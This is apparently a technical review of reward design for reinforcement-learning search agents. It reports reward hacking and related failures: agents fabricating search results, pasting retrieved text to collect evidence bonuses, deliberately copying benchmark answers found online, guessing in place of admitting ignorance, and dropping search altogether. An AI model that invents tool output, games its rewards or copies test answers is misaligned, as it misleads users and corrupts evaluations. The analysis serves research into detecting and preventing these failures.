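Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, retrained Search-R1 with PPO and compared EM and token F1 as rewards. They kept its data and search engine but used a prompt that doesn't ask for written reasoning. In the F1 run, sharp drops in the training score coincided with drops in the answer rate, the share of rollouts that end with an answer. Accuracy on the questions the agent answered stayed about the same.

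The score is the answer rate multiplied by the accuracy on answered questions. If that accuracy is 0.5 and the answer rate falls from 100 to 60 per cent, the score falls from 0.5 to 0.3. Withholding answers therefore lowered the reward, so the behaviour fails the first condition of the test and is a training collapse.

Xu and colleagues attribute missing answers to the fact that a missing answer and a wrong answer both earn 0. They argue that the agent therefore falls into the simpler habit of not answering. But equal rewards for those two outcomes don't favor silence. An answer with probability p of being right earns p on average, so answering earns more than staying silent whenever p is above 0.

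When wrong and missing answers both score zero, the agent has little reason to finish if it is unlikely to be right. In a GRPO group with one right answer, a wrong answer and a missing one get the same negative advantage, so the update discourages both equally. In a group with no right answer, every advantage is zero, so the agent learns nothing about finishing.

The problem can also get worse over time, because an agent that answers less often gives training fewer chances to reward answering. If the agent always answers and is right 40 per cent of the time, about 92 per cent of groups of five rollouts contain a correct one. If it answers only one time in ten, with the same accuracy, about 18 per cent do. Xu and colleagues used PPO, which doesn't compare rollouts in groups, but a falling answer rate still leaves fewer rewarded rollouts to learn from.

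Giving missing and wrong answers the same zero reward can't be the whole cause of the collapse, because the EM reward does this too, and the EM run with the same prompt didn't collapse. F1 even rewards answering slightly more than EM does, since a wrong answer may share a word with the gold answer. Xu and colleagues also show that an agent trained on EM with the original reasoning prompt ended up in the same state, so the collapse doesn't require the F1 reward.

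They suggest that the agent withholds answers to minimise risk, but their data count against this. A cautious agent would withhold its most doubtful answers, which would raise accuracy on the remaining questions. Accuracy stayed roughly level, which suggests that the agent was failing to finish largely regardless of what it knew.

*CodeScout* (2026) describes a 14B agent that searches a code repository for the files and functions relevant to a task. Its reward was the sum of three F1 scores. In early runs, the reward fell to near zero because the agent often used up its permitted steps without submitting anything. The developers added 1 point for finishing in exactly the maximum number of steps. Taken literally, this rule discourages the agent from running over but also rewards it for using every step, even if its final submission is wrong.

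A missing answer is also different from a refusal. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), the agent may end a search by stating that it doesn't have enough information, and this counts as an outcome separate from any answer. A user learns something from a refusal, but not from a rollout that breaks off. Under plain EM or F1, both normally get a reward of 0, as does a confident wrong answer.

### A small penalty for not answering

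Xu and colleagues then changed the reward so that a missing answer costs something. Their F1+ reward is

F1+ = F1 − 0.1 × [no search] − 0.1 × [no answer]

where each bracket is 1 if the agent omitted that step and 0 otherwise. The table shows what different rollouts earn, assuming that a wrong answer shares no words with the gold answer.

| Rollout | F1 | F1+ |
|---|---|---|
| Searches and answers correctly | 1 | 1 |
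| Answers correctly without searching | 1 | 0.9 |
| Searches and answers wrongly | 0 | 0 |
| Searches and gives no answer | 0 | −0.1 |
| Answers wrongly without searching | 0 | −0.1 |
| Does neither | 0 | −0.2 |

A wrong answer now earns 0.1 more reward than no answer. GRPO would amplify this small difference. If four rollouts search and answer wrongly and a fifth searches but gives no answer, the four get an advantage of 0.5 each and the fifth gets −2, whereas previously all five got 0. PPO, which Xu and colleagues used for this comparison, doesn't rescale the penalty within a group.

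F1+ stopped the fall in the answer rate and gave the best average scores across the seven test sets:

| Training reward | 7B, average EM | 7B, average F1 | 3B, average EM | 3B, average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.391 | 0.471 | 0.288 | 0.350 |
| EM | 0.422 | 0.496 | 0.297 | 0.352 |
| F1+ | 0.429 | 0.525 | 0.321 | 0.400 |

The 7B agent trained on plain F1 scores lower than the EM agent even on F1. Xu and colleagues attribute this partly to answer length, which averaged 2.85 for the F1 agent and 2.42 for the EM agent in the first 250 steps. Greater length would explain a lower EM score but doesn't explain a lower F1 score well, so the collapse probably had a larger effect.

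With the 7B model, the F1+ agent scored only 0.007 higher in average EM than the EM agent, which did better on PopQA and Bamboogle. The tables give one score per setting with no spread across repeated runs, so a gap this small could be chance. F1+ adds both penalties at once, so the comparison doesn't show whether the penalty for missing answers would have been enough without the one for missing searches. An EM agent trained with the same penalties might also have improved, but Xu and colleagues report no such run.

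### Why earlier work preferred F1

The usual argument for F1, repeated in *SAAS* (2026), is that it gives a smoother signal than a reward of 0 or 1. Earlier comparisons supported this argument. In *R1-Searcher*, the agent trained with F1 beat the one trained with EM by a wide margin, and in Jayadas and colleagues' experiments the EM reward came last at every seed.

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments differ in how they score wrong and missing answers. A rollout with no answer would presumably break R1-Searcher's format rule and lose points. The 0.1 floor in one of Jayadas and colleagues' rewards creates the same gap between a wrong answer and none as F1+ does. But their plain F1 reward also beat EM without that gap.

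Timing may explain that. Jayadas and colleagues started from a weak model that rarely gave exact matches, so partial credit was especially useful, and they compared the rewards at the same stage of training. Xu and colleagues trained for 600 steps and describe the first 250 as stable. A comparison that stops before training becomes unstable would show only the benefit of F1. F1 most likely helps a weak agent learn faster but needs an explicit penalty for unfinished rollouts if training goes on for long.

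### When doing less does pay

Penalizing actions instead of omissions can give an agent a higher reward for doing less. *PiCA* (2026) tests an F1 reward with a penalty for each search step. If the penalty is c per search, an agent that searches twice and fails receives −2c, while one that gives up at once receives 0. Giving up is the better choice whenever two searches would succeed with a probability below 2c. The penalty sped up learning at first, but the agent then shortened its responses to avoid it, and its F1 score collapsed after training step 100.

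This is closer to reward hacking than the missing answers in Xu and colleagues' run, because the reward favours shorter rollouts on hard questions. It would fully qualify as reward hacking if the total reward, including penalties, held up while accuracy fell. *SAAS* avoids this incentive by penalising searches only when the answer is fully correct, so the agent has no reason to stop trying when a search fails.

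A search agent can also reach a high answer rate by no longer searching. *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026) tracks a system of several cooperating models on the same 1,000 questions while training its searcher on final-answer rewards. Between steps 300 and 400, the share of attempts that ended in an answer rose from 49.9 to 99.3 per cent. Over the same steps, the share with no recorded search rose from 0.5 to 100 per cent, and exact match fell from 26.0 to 21.8 per cent. With unanswered questions counted as wrong, this means accuracy on the answered ones fell from about 52 to 22 per cent.

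### Repeated reasoning tags

Search-R1's original prompt asks for reasoning between two markers, or tags. When Xu and colleagues trained with this prompt and the EM reward, the number of reasoning blocks rose sharply as performance collapsed. In one rollout from when the problem first appeared, the agent wrote several nearly empty blocks about the Jacksonville Jaguars but still searched and gave the right answer, 2017. After the collapse, another agent searched for the date of the first Curious George book and read that it was 1941. It then repeated "1941" in block after block but never submitted it. Submitting 1941 would have earned nothing anyway, because the gold answer was 1939.

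Xu and colleagues suggest that the agent had found a shortcut in which more tags go with higher rewards. To test this, they measured the correlation between the number of reasoning tags in each rollout and its reward. The correlation was 0.43 just before the collapse, compared with −0.05 in stable training. They describe the measurement as covering the 10 steps before the collapse in the main text, but 100 steps in the appendix.

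Even ten steps contain about 5,000 rollouts, so the correlation is unlikely to be sampling noise. It is weak evidence for other reasons:

- The EM reward reads only the final answer, so an extra reasoning tag can't raise it directly.
- The prompt asks for a new reasoning block after each search. A rollout that searches and then answers will therefore contain more tags than one that breaks off early, and will also be right more often.
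- The window comes from a single run, and the researchers chose it because a collapse followed.
- If the stable run used the prompt without reasoning, its rollouts would contain few tags, and a correlation near zero would be unsurprising.

The correlation could still affect training. If successful rollouts happen to contain more tags, the update will reinforce those tags along with everything else, even though they earn no reward by themselves. The model could then produce more and more tags until they leave no room for the answer. A better test would be to delete the surplus blocks from a sample of rollouts, let the model continue from there, and see whether its accuracy changes.

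Xu and colleagues fixed this by replacing the prompt with one instructing the model to search when it needs to and use the results directly to answer, without changing the reward. Training became stable, and the average EM rose from 0.403 to 0.422 for the 7B model and from 0.289 to 0.297 for the 3B model. On 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, which contain multi-hop questions, the 7B agent did slightly worse than before.

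Wu, Xie and colleagues found similar repetition in their GRPO runs. The agents' text first turned into a mixture of letters and symbols, then into repeated words, often the reasoning tag. Negative advantages outweighed positive ones for almost all of training. The researchers hypothesize that training kept pushing the model away from well-written rollouts with wrong answers and had too few successes to keep it near ordinary language.

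The researchers changed how training used the reward without changing the reward itself. They inserted the opening reasoning tag automatically so that the model no longer learned whether to write it, softened the penalty on intermediate searches that were probably useful, and scaled up the positive advantages at the answer step to match the negative ones. With all three changes, by their measure, none of the 7B agent's test outputs were garbled, and its average F1 rose from 49.15 to 56.70 per cent. A defect in the reward would probably have persisted despite these changes, so the repeated tags look like a training failure.

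### Invented search results

The third behaviour appeared in KG-R1, the agent in *Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025). KG-R1 answers questions by querying a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as links between entities, such as a film and its director. Its developers normally train it with a method based on GRPO. They report that when they switched to PPO, the agent began to fabricate retrieved content in the expected format, and they call this reward hacking.

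In the developers' example, the agent was asked who directed *Inception*. It wrote a sensible query, then invented a search result naming Christopher Nolan, Barack Obama, Elon Musk, Albert Einstein and Michael Jordan. Its answer credited Nolan as director and the other four as co-directors. The developers say the critic couldn't distinguish the invented output from real data.

The critic, PPO's second network, reads the rollout so far and predicts the reward the agent will finally receive. Suppose that it predicts 0.3 before the invented results and 0.8 after them, and that the final reward is 0. PPO can turn these numbers into advantages in two ways:

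- It can credit each step with the change in the prediction. The invented results then get 0.5 and the final answer gets −0.8, so training encourages the fabrication and blames the answer.
- It can credit each step with the final reward minus the prediction at that point. The invented results then get −0.3 and the answer gets −0.8, so training discourages both.

In practice, a setting determines the mix of the two methods, so fooling the critic encourages fabrication only if the mix gives enough weight to the first. KG-R1's developers say only that they used their training library's default settings for PPO.

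Fooling the critic should also stop working sooner than fooling the reward function, because training continually adjusts the critic to predict the rewards that agents actually receive. If invented results keep ending in a reward of 0, the critic's predictions after them should fall and the benefit should disappear. Training doesn't correct a reward function that accepts invented results, so the function would reward them every time.

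It is unclear whether KG-R1's actual reward favored the invented block and the extra names. One part of the reward is a point for retrieval recall. If the scoring program searched the model's own text, the invented block would earn that point because it contains Nolan's name. But the developers define the score over queries that the agent executed, which suggests that only real output counts. The other part scores the answer, using F1 according to the appendix. Under F1, an answer with five names, one of them right, scores 0.33, while "Christopher Nolan" alone scores 1, so the extra names would lower the reward.

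In this experiment, the developers switched to PPO and also removed the rewards for well-formed steps and valid queries. The share of questions answered correctly fell from 82.75 to 59.62 per cent on WebQSP, a set of mostly simple questions, and from 65.31 to 35.66 per cent on the harder ComplexWebQuestions. Removing those rewards but keeping the original algorithm had lowered the scores to 69.29 and 52.03 per cent. More than half of the first drop and nearly half of the second could therefore come from the missing rewards, which had encouraged the agent to make real queries.

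The evidence for reward hacking is thus one example and the developers' description, with no fabrication rate or curve showing that the reward rose. It shows that the agent invented search results, but not that doing so increased its reward.

KG-R1's standard method does not use a critic, so invented search results cannot gain credit from a critic that overvalues them. It samples 16 rollouts per question for the 3B model and compares each step's reward with the average over all steps in the group. An invented result gains credit only if it raises the computed reward, which could still happen if the reward function accepted the invented text.

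Agents can also learn to invent search results before reinforcement learning begins, from the example rollouts used in supervised training. *OffSeeker* (2026) includes a prompt for filtering out rollouts in which the model claims to have search results it never obtained, or claims that a tool call succeeded when the tool returned nothing useful. Pausing the model at the end of each query to insert the real results, as Search-R1's software does, gives it fewer opportunities to invent them. But a model can still write a fake result without issuing a query first, so the scoring program needs its own record of what the search engine returned.

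## Copying retrieved text instead of extracting the answer

Some developers reward a search agent for the notes or evidence it writes between searching and answering. A scoring program gives credit if the gold answer appears anywhere in this text. An agent can earn the credit by pasting in everything the search engine returned, without working out which part answers the question. Verbatim copying is an exploit when pasting everything earns as much as picking out the relevant text.

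Copying can be legitimate. The correct answer to the fragrance question, "McComb, Mississippi", is a string taken straight from a passage, and EM requires it. Quoting a relevant sentence is also legitimate, and some developers ask for it. In *R-Search*, for example, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) instruct their agent to give its evidence in the original wording. Copying is a fault when the agent does not select text to fit the question. If a question about Britney Spears's first album returned the same passages, an agent that extracts evidence would write a different block, whereas an agent that pastes would write the same one.

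### Rewards for containing the gold answer

AutoRefine, the agent that Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) present in *Search and Refine During Think*, summarises the documents in a "refine" block after each search. Its reward is:

- the token F1 of the final answer, if that is above 0
- 0.1 if the F1 is 0 but every word of the gold answer appears somewhere in the refine blocks
- 0 otherwise

*SIGHT* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule. Its agent writes an evidence block after each search and earns 0.2 if its final answer has an F1 of 0 but the gold answer appears in the evidence. Neither rule depends on the block's length.

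Suppose the agent answers "Houston" to the fragrance question and scores 0. It has retrieved three passages totaling about 600 tokens (words or parts of words), and one of them gives the singer's birthplace.

| Text in the evidence block | Approximate length | AutoRefine reward | SIGHT reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Britney Spears was born in McComb, Mississippi" | 10 tokens | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| All three passages, copied whole | 600 tokens | 0.1 | 0.2 |
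| One sentence about the fragrance | 10 tokens | 0 | 0 |

Pasting is also safer than selecting. When the passages contain the answer, pasting them earns 0.1 under AutoRefine's rule, while an agent that selects the right sentence 70 per cent of the time would earn 0.07 on average. A long block can also earn credit by accident, because the rule as Shi and colleagues write it requires only that the gold answer's words appear, in any order. Some HotpotQA questions, for example, have "no" as their gold answer, and three whole passages may well contain that word.

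GRPO magnifies this small bonus, just as it magnifies a small penalty for not answering. If all five rollouts in a group answer wrongly and only one earns the 0.1, its advantage is 2. If another rollout in the group answers correctly and earns 1, the rollout that pasted text has an advantage of −0.31, compared with −0.56 for the three that earn nothing. The incentive to paste is therefore strongest on questions that the agent can't yet answer.

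Despite this incentive, AutoRefine's agent learned to shorten the documents instead of pasting whole passages. Its refine blocks averaged 100 to 200 tokens, compared with at least 600 for the documents, and by the end of training they contained the gold answer about as often as the documents did. The prompt's request for a summary may have helped, as may the rule that the agent earns the bonus only when its answer is wrong. An agent could still exploit AutoRefine's reward by copying, but Shi and colleagues' results don't show this happening.

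The bonus probably improved the agent. Without it, average EM fell from 0.405 to 0.376 for the 3B base model and from 0.396 to 0.360 for the instruction-tuned one. Shi and colleagues also report that refine blocks contained the gold answer about 20 per cent more often with the bonus, but this is weaker evidence because it measures what the bonus rewards.

Zhong and colleagues report no copying either. Removing their evidence reward lowered the 3B agent's average EM from 37.30 to 36.45 per cent, and removing the evidence step lowered it to 36.89. These gaps are too small to show much about the reward.

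### Where training did increase copying

The clearest measurements of copying come from a neighbouring task, in which a model writes a long answer from passages it receives with the question. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained models to raise the share of sentences in their answers that the passages support, as judged by a separate checker model. Copied sentences nearly always pass such a check. If s_c is the share of copied sentences that pass, s_a the share of the model's own sentences that pass, and ρ the proportion of sentences that are copied, then

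reward = s_a + ρ × (s_c − s_a)

Suppose that 95 per cent of copied sentences and 80 per cent of the model's own sentences pass. Raising the copied proportion from 0.4 to 0.7 then raises the reward from 0.86 to 0.905, even though the model's own sentences are no more reliable.

The table shows the results when Pham and colleagues trained the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model with this reward. An empty sentence is one that the checker accepts based on the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. All rows except length are percentages.

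| Measure | No training | GRPO | GRPO with a penalty for moving away from the original model | GRPO with a copying penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 87.1 | 98.9 | 92.3 | 92.0 |
| EM | 45.5 | 27.6 | 41.8 | 20.2 |
| Words copied | 38.8 | 72.8 | 39.2 | 11.8 |
| Length in words | 73.5 | 13.7 | 60.0 | 36.9 |
| Empty sentences | 21.5 | 18.1 | 28.5 | 67.4 |
| Refusals | 6.1 | 0.0 | 14.7 | 64.5 |

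Plain GRPO meets all three conditions for reward hacking because the reward rose, an independent measure fell, and the copying is visible in the answers. With answers of 74 words, the score in the EM row must in effect be CEM, so part of the fall comes from the answers becoming shorter. Users would still notice the loss, since the trained model gave them less information.

The copying penalty removed most of the copying but led the model to pass the check in another way. The model refused nearly two thirds of the questions and filled many of its remaining answers with empty sentences, which the checker also accepts.

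GRPO contributes to the problem because it gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage. In Pham and colleagues' samples from untrained models, GRPO would have reinforced 72.0 per cent of the copied sentences whose probability it changed, and 75.5 per cent of the sentences that the model wrote itself and the passages supported. They therefore gave each sentence its own advantage and credited it only if it was not copied, was not empty and was supported by the passages. Across four models and five datasets, the median error rate in the models' own sentences fell by 38 per cent, as scored by an independent judge. But two judge models that compared whole answers rated the results only about as good as the untrained model's. Withholding credit from every copied sentence would also work badly for an evidence block, where developers want well-chosen quotations.

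The tendency to copy is older than search agents. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that reinforcement learning consistently made summarisation models copy more. Labellers were told to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but not copying, and copying was the easiest way to be accurate.

Models also copy when no reward encourages it. Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Copy Less, Ground More*, gave seven existing models long arithmetic problems with a lot of irrelevant text. Even with the shortest prompts, between 20.0 and 43.7 per cent of the short fragments in the models' reasoning also appeared in the prompt. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 55 to 64 per cent of the longest problems correctly when it copied little, but almost none when it copied heavily. When it answered correctly, it copied more from the relevant text and less from the rest. Researchers therefore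 can't attribute a high rate of copying after training to the reward without knowing how much the model copied before.

### Rewards that discourage copying

A reward can test whether the evidence is useful instead of checking it for a string. R-Search gives the question and the agent's evidence to a frozen model from another family, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which writes an answer. The evidence reward is the token F1 of that answer. Its maximum is 1, the same as for the reward on the agent's own answer, and the agent receives it even if its own answer is wrong.

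Whether this discourages pasting depends on how much irrelevant text lowers the second model's accuracy. A separate experiment suggests that the effect is small. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared a 1.5B model's answers from full passages with its answers from short extracts. Its EM on NQ was 41.97 per cent with the passages and 41.14 with the extracts, and on HotpotQA it was 19.20 with the passages and 20.46 with the extracts. If R-Search's second model behaves similarly, an agent that pastes everything would lose at most about 1.3 points.

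In R-Search, removing the evidence step and its rewards together lowered average F1 by 3.2 points for the 3B agent and 1.4 points for the 7B agent, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the rewards. The reward has no length term, and the prompt asks for all potentially relevant information, which may encourage long evidence blocks.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues added a length term. Their model, EviOmni, reads a set of passages, reasons about them and then writes an extract. To score the extract, the software has the model answer from it alone, without the passages or the reasoning. The total reward combines a format score, a length score that favours extracts much shorter than the passages, and the F1 scores of this answer and two others. A simple length term shows why this works. If the reward fell by 0.1 × (extract length / passage length), pasting all 600 tokens would lower it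 by 0.1 and cancel AutoRefine's bonus, while a 10-token sentence would lower it by less than 0.002.

The extracts on NQ were 38.1 times shorter than the passages for the 1.5B model and 17.9 times shorter for the 7B model. EM was 0.8 and 1.8 points lower, respectively, than with the full passages. Zhao, Huang and colleagues wanted short evidence for speed and to keep out irrelevant text, so their work provides a safeguard against copying but doesn't show that agents copy.

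Rewarding evidence for being short and for letting a second model answer correctly creates a different loophole, because the shortest such evidence is the answer itself. An agent that writes only "McComb, Mississippi" as its evidence would do well on both measures, even if it guessed the name from memory. A program could require the evidence to be a full sentence that appears word for word in the retrieved text. Copying would then be part of the safeguard, because the agent could not invent its evidence.

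Precision-based rewards penalize irrelevant material. Fang and colleagues give 1 for a correct answer, add credit for the share of the reasoning that overlaps with relevant parts of the prompt, and subtract a penalty for overlap with the rest. They include the penalty because a model could otherwise earn the overlap credit by copying the whole prompt. Their reward improved average scores by up to 4.6 points over training on correctness alone and reduced copying. It could still favour a model that quotes the relevant passage and does little else, because reasoning in the model's own words lowers the overlap share.

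*SEEDS* (2026) describes a search agent that sees previews of documents and chooses which to open. It earns credit the first time it opens each relevant document and loses credit for opening irrelevant ones. The scoring program reads only text that the search software inserted, so the agent gains nothing by writing or pasting text that looks like a search result. The method needs labels for the relevant documents, which HotpotQA supplies but most real questions lack.

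Another option is to give the evidence bonus only when the final answer is correct, as *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) does with its reward for merging search results. Failed rollouts then can't earn credit by pasting retrieved text, but the agent also loses the partial credit that AutoRefine gives on hard questions.

### Copying the question as the search query

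Agents that write search queries can take a shortcut by submitting the user's question unchanged. In *SAGE*, Wang, Gong and colleagues (2025) trained models to rewrite questions into better queries. The reward was NDCG@10, a score between 0 and 1 that is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. When they reproduced earlier methods, the models quickly settled on copying the question, which the researchers call reward hacking.

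Models copied the question because the original scored better than the average rewrite, and earlier prompts explicitly allowed copying. On HotpotQA, the original questions scored 0.663, while rewrites by an untrained Qwen3-4B model scored 0.637. Wang and colleagues tried two remedies, a prompt that encourages rewriting and a penalty for a query identical to the question. They report the penalty as 0.05 in the text but 0.02 in the results.

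| Setting | NDCG@10 | Share of queries changed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that allows the original question | 0.671 | 0.509 |
| Prompt that encourages rewriting | 0.694 | 0.951 |
| Prompt that encourages rewriting, plus the penalty | 0.692 | 0.998 |

The new prompt accounted for most of the change, and the penalty slightly lowered the retrieval score. An agent could avoid the penalty by changing a single word, so the last column doesn't show how many rewrites were meaningful.

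This behaviour is closer to a failure of exploration than to reward hacking. The copied question earned a high reward because it retrieved relevant documents, so the reward and the goal largely agreed. One reason to doubt this is that, according to Wang and colleagues, many search models were trained on these same benchmarks and are sensitive to exact phrasing. If so, the original wording has an advantage in the benchmark that a real user's question wouldn't have.

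### Finding the benchmark's answers online

Copying the question into a search engine may also lead an agent to a page that contains the question and its answer. This is unlikely for agents that search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, but agents with access to the live web can find benchmark datasets and discussions of them. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) separates three levels of exposure:

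- The search results include addresses that reveal a benchmark's name or a question's identifier.
- The agent finds context about the benchmark question that narrows the search.
- The agent finds the question together with its gold answer, and only has to copy it.

At the third level, the answer passes the ordinary checks: it matches the gold answer, a judge model accepts it, and the retrieved text supports it. But the score no longer measures the ability to find and combine information. Suppose an agent answers 40 per cent of questions correctly by ordinary searching, but for one question in twenty it always finds a page that gives the answer. Its score rises to 43 per cent, a gain as large as many of the differences between published training methods.

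Such cases are hard to judge because a search agent's job is to retrieve outside information. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) includes instructions for a judge model that looks for reward hacking. Under these instructions, retrieving the answer from outside the task environment counts as hacking, whichever tool the agent used, but the agent may read a software library's documentation and then write a correct solution. The equivalent rule for a search agent would allow sources about the subject of the question but not copies of the benchmark's answers.

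An agent may also find an answer page by accident, but *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes a case with strong signs of deliberate use. The agent went to a source that contained the answers, requested its text verbatim, and reproduced details from it in its submission.

These three works concern evaluation, where intent helps determine whether a score is fair. In training, an accidental discovery could cause the same harm as a deliberate one, because the update reinforces whatever queries led to the page. Developers can reduce the risk by using a fixed document collection or filtering out pages that contain the training questions. If a page gets through, discarding the rollout is fairer than giving it a reward of 0, which would also discourage the reasonable searches that led there.

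## Answering from memory instead of searching

A search agent can skip the search engine and answer from parametric memory, the knowledge stored in its weights. An outcome reward gives a lucky guess the same score as an answer the agent found and checked.

Unlike padding, answering from memory earns reward only when the answer is correct. But no retrieved text supports the answer, so users can't check it, and it may be out of date. The habit can also lower accuracy on questions the agent can't answer from memory.

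### When a direct answer is reasonable

It is reasonable to let agents answer directly, because searching takes time and money and irrelevant passages can mislead a model that would otherwise have answered correctly. The Search-R1 prompt, which *Beyond Outcome Reward* also uses, allows the model to answer directly if it needs no further external knowledge, so an agent that names the capital of France without searching is following its instructions.

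Whether a direct answer is an exploit depends on whether the agent knew it, and a single rollout can't show this. A developer could take the questions that an agent answered directly and make it search for the answers. If it got 90 of 100 right from memory and 91 after searching, it was reasonable to skip the search. If the scores were 40 and 65, it was often guessing. Asking each question several times with the search engine switched off can also help, because a model that knows an answer tends to repeat it, though this isn't proof because models can also repeat the same mistake.

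*Dr. Free* (Qian, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measures the gain from searching without requiring the model to write an answer. It computes the average log-probability per token that a model gives the gold answer, first from the question alone and then with retrieved passages added. The difference is the gain. If the typical probability of a token rises from 0.05 to 0.9, the gain is ln(0.9/0.05), or about 2.9, and the model needed the passages. If it rises from 0.9 to 0.95, the gain is about 0.05, and searching adds almost nothing. Qian and colleagues use this measure to score training questions, but developers could apply it to the questions that an agent chose to answer without searching.

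A model can earn a lot of reward on the usual benchmarks from memory alone. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) reports a test of two models on 3,869 benchmark questions without retrieval. A DeepSeek model answered 36.65 per cent exactly right and Qwen3-32B 18.58 per cent. Qwen therefore answered nearly one question in five from memory, though the researchers took its lower score as confirmation that its correct answers depend on the evidence it receives.

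Models can answer some questions correctly by guessing. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), researchers asked six leading models questions about a collection of documents without showing them the documents, and told them to guess if unsure. Random guessing would answer about 3 per cent of all the questions correctly, because some ask for a yes or no or offer two options. The models did better than chance on those two-choice questions, which suggests that they also knew some of the answers.

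### What a guess earns

Suppose that a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer costs c, and abstaining, which means stating that the information is insufficient, earns a. If the agent is right with probability p, answering earns p − c(1 − p) on average. Answering therefore pays better than abstaining when

p > (a + c) / (1 + c)

Plain EM sets both a and c to 0, so the threshold is 0 and every guess is worth making. The table applies the formula to an agent whose best guess at a birthplace is Paris, which has a 0.4 probability of being correct.

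| Reward for a wrong answer | Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed to answer | Expected reward for "Paris" | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Above 0 | 0.40 | Answer |
| 0 | 0.2 | Above 0.20 | 0.40 | Answer |
| −0.5 | 0 | Above 0.33 | 0.10 | Answer |
| −0.5 | 0.2 | Above 0.47 | 0.10 | Abstain |
| −1 | 0 | Above 0.50 | −0.20 | Abstain |

A penalty for wrong answers helps only if it doesn't also apply to abstentions. In the *R1-Searcher* comparison of rewards, the EM reward was −1 for any output that didn't match the gold answer. Abstaining would also have scored −1, so a = −1 and c = 1, and the confidence threshold for answering is again 0.

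In *BAPO*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model admits that it doesn't know before and after this kind of training. They told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the ReSearch agent trained from it, to write "I DON'T KNOW" if they couldn't solve a question. On a test of only 80 questions, such replies fell from 15 (18.75 per cent) before training to about 3 (3.65 per cent) after it. Correct answers rose from 33 to 41 and wrong answers from 32 to about 36, so training replaced some of the admissions with errors.

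The formula explains why an agent guesses instead of abstaining, but not why it guesses instead of searching. If the agent is right 40 per cent of the time from memory and 60 per cent of the time after searching, EM favours searching. Early in training, however, the agent may write malformed queries or run out of permitted actions. If it is then right only 30 per cent of the time when it searches, training favours answering from memory, and the agent gets less practice at searching. The agent that Jin and colleagues trained on random passages, which soon stopped searching, is an extreme case.

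GRPO also neither encourages nor discourages skipping the search on easy questions when all five rollouts in a group answer correctly from memory, because every advantage is then 0.

### An audit of agents trained on exact match

The researchers behind *Beyond Outcome Reward* trained 3B and 7B Qwen2.5 agents on the EM reward and then examined their searches on the seven usual test sets. They looked for three faults:

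- The agent answers without searching.
- The agent issues the same query more than once.
- The agent makes an invalid search, such as a malformed or blank query.

They compared rollouts that had at least one of these faults with rollouts that had none. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Measure | 3B, faulty | 3B, clean | 7B, faulty | 7B, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 19.78 | 52.04 | 17.4 | 56.90 |
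| Retrieval recall | 43.23 | 64.48 | 37.43 | 67.92 |

These gaps are large, but they combine three different faults. A rollout without a search retrieves nothing, so its retrieval recall is 0. Since 43.23 per cent of the faulty 3B rollouts retrieved the gold answer, at most 57 per cent of them skipped searching. Faulty rollouts made up 23.36 per cent of the 3B agent's total, so the agent answered purely from memory on at most about 13 per cent of questions.

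The size of the EM gap is also uncertain. When weighted for the 23.36 per cent of rollouts that were faulty, the recall figures in the table average 59.5 per cent, matching the reported overall recall. The EM figures average 44.5 per cent, but the reported overall EM is 36.00 per cent. If the EM for faulty rollouts is correct, clean rollouts would have to score about 41 per cent to match the overall EM, and the gap would be about 21 points instead of 32.

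A more basic problem is that hard questions may cause both the faults and the wrong answers. Suppose that half the questions are easy and half are hard, and that the agent answers 70 per cent of the easy ones and 20 per cent of the hard ones correctly, however it searches. If 10 per cent of its rollouts on easy questions and 50 per cent on hard ones are faulty, the faulty rollouts will average 28 per cent correct and the clean ones 52 per cent. That is a gap of 24 points, even though the faults did no harm.

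This explanation is plausible for repeated queries, since an agent is likely to repeat a query when it can't find something. It is less clear for skipped searches. An agent that skips the search when it is confident will do so mostly on easy questions, which would make answering without a search look better than it is. The pooled comparison can't separate these effects.

*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) controls for difficulty by comparing rollouts on the same question. It covers 830 questions and 4,919 rollouts from several agents. On 366 of the questions, some agents retrieved the gold evidence and others didn't. The agents that retrieved it answered correctly 73.8 per cent of the time, and the others 2.2 per cent.

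On those questions, memory was almost useless. This is stronger evidence than the pooled audit that retrieval matters, although it compares different agents, and the better searchers may also reason better. It is also weak evidence about NQ or TriviaQA, where models answer many questions from memory. The researchers also dropped runs that were too short, which may have removed some runs that answered directly.

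### Teaching the agent to search first

*R1-Searcher* describes a model that stopped retrieving entirely. Its developers train in two stages, and when they left out the first stage, their Llama model answered every question directly. The first stage uses 350 questions of medium difficulty and this reward:

- 0.5 if the agent searches at least once
- 0.5 if the output has the correct format

The first training stage does not reward correct answers, so a well-formed rollout with one irrelevant query and a wrong answer gets the full reward of 1. Searching more than once does not increase the reward. This stage teaches the agent how to call the search engine, which it needs to know before it can learn that searching helps. The second stage drops the search reward and scores the answer by token F1, with a deduction of 2 for a format error.

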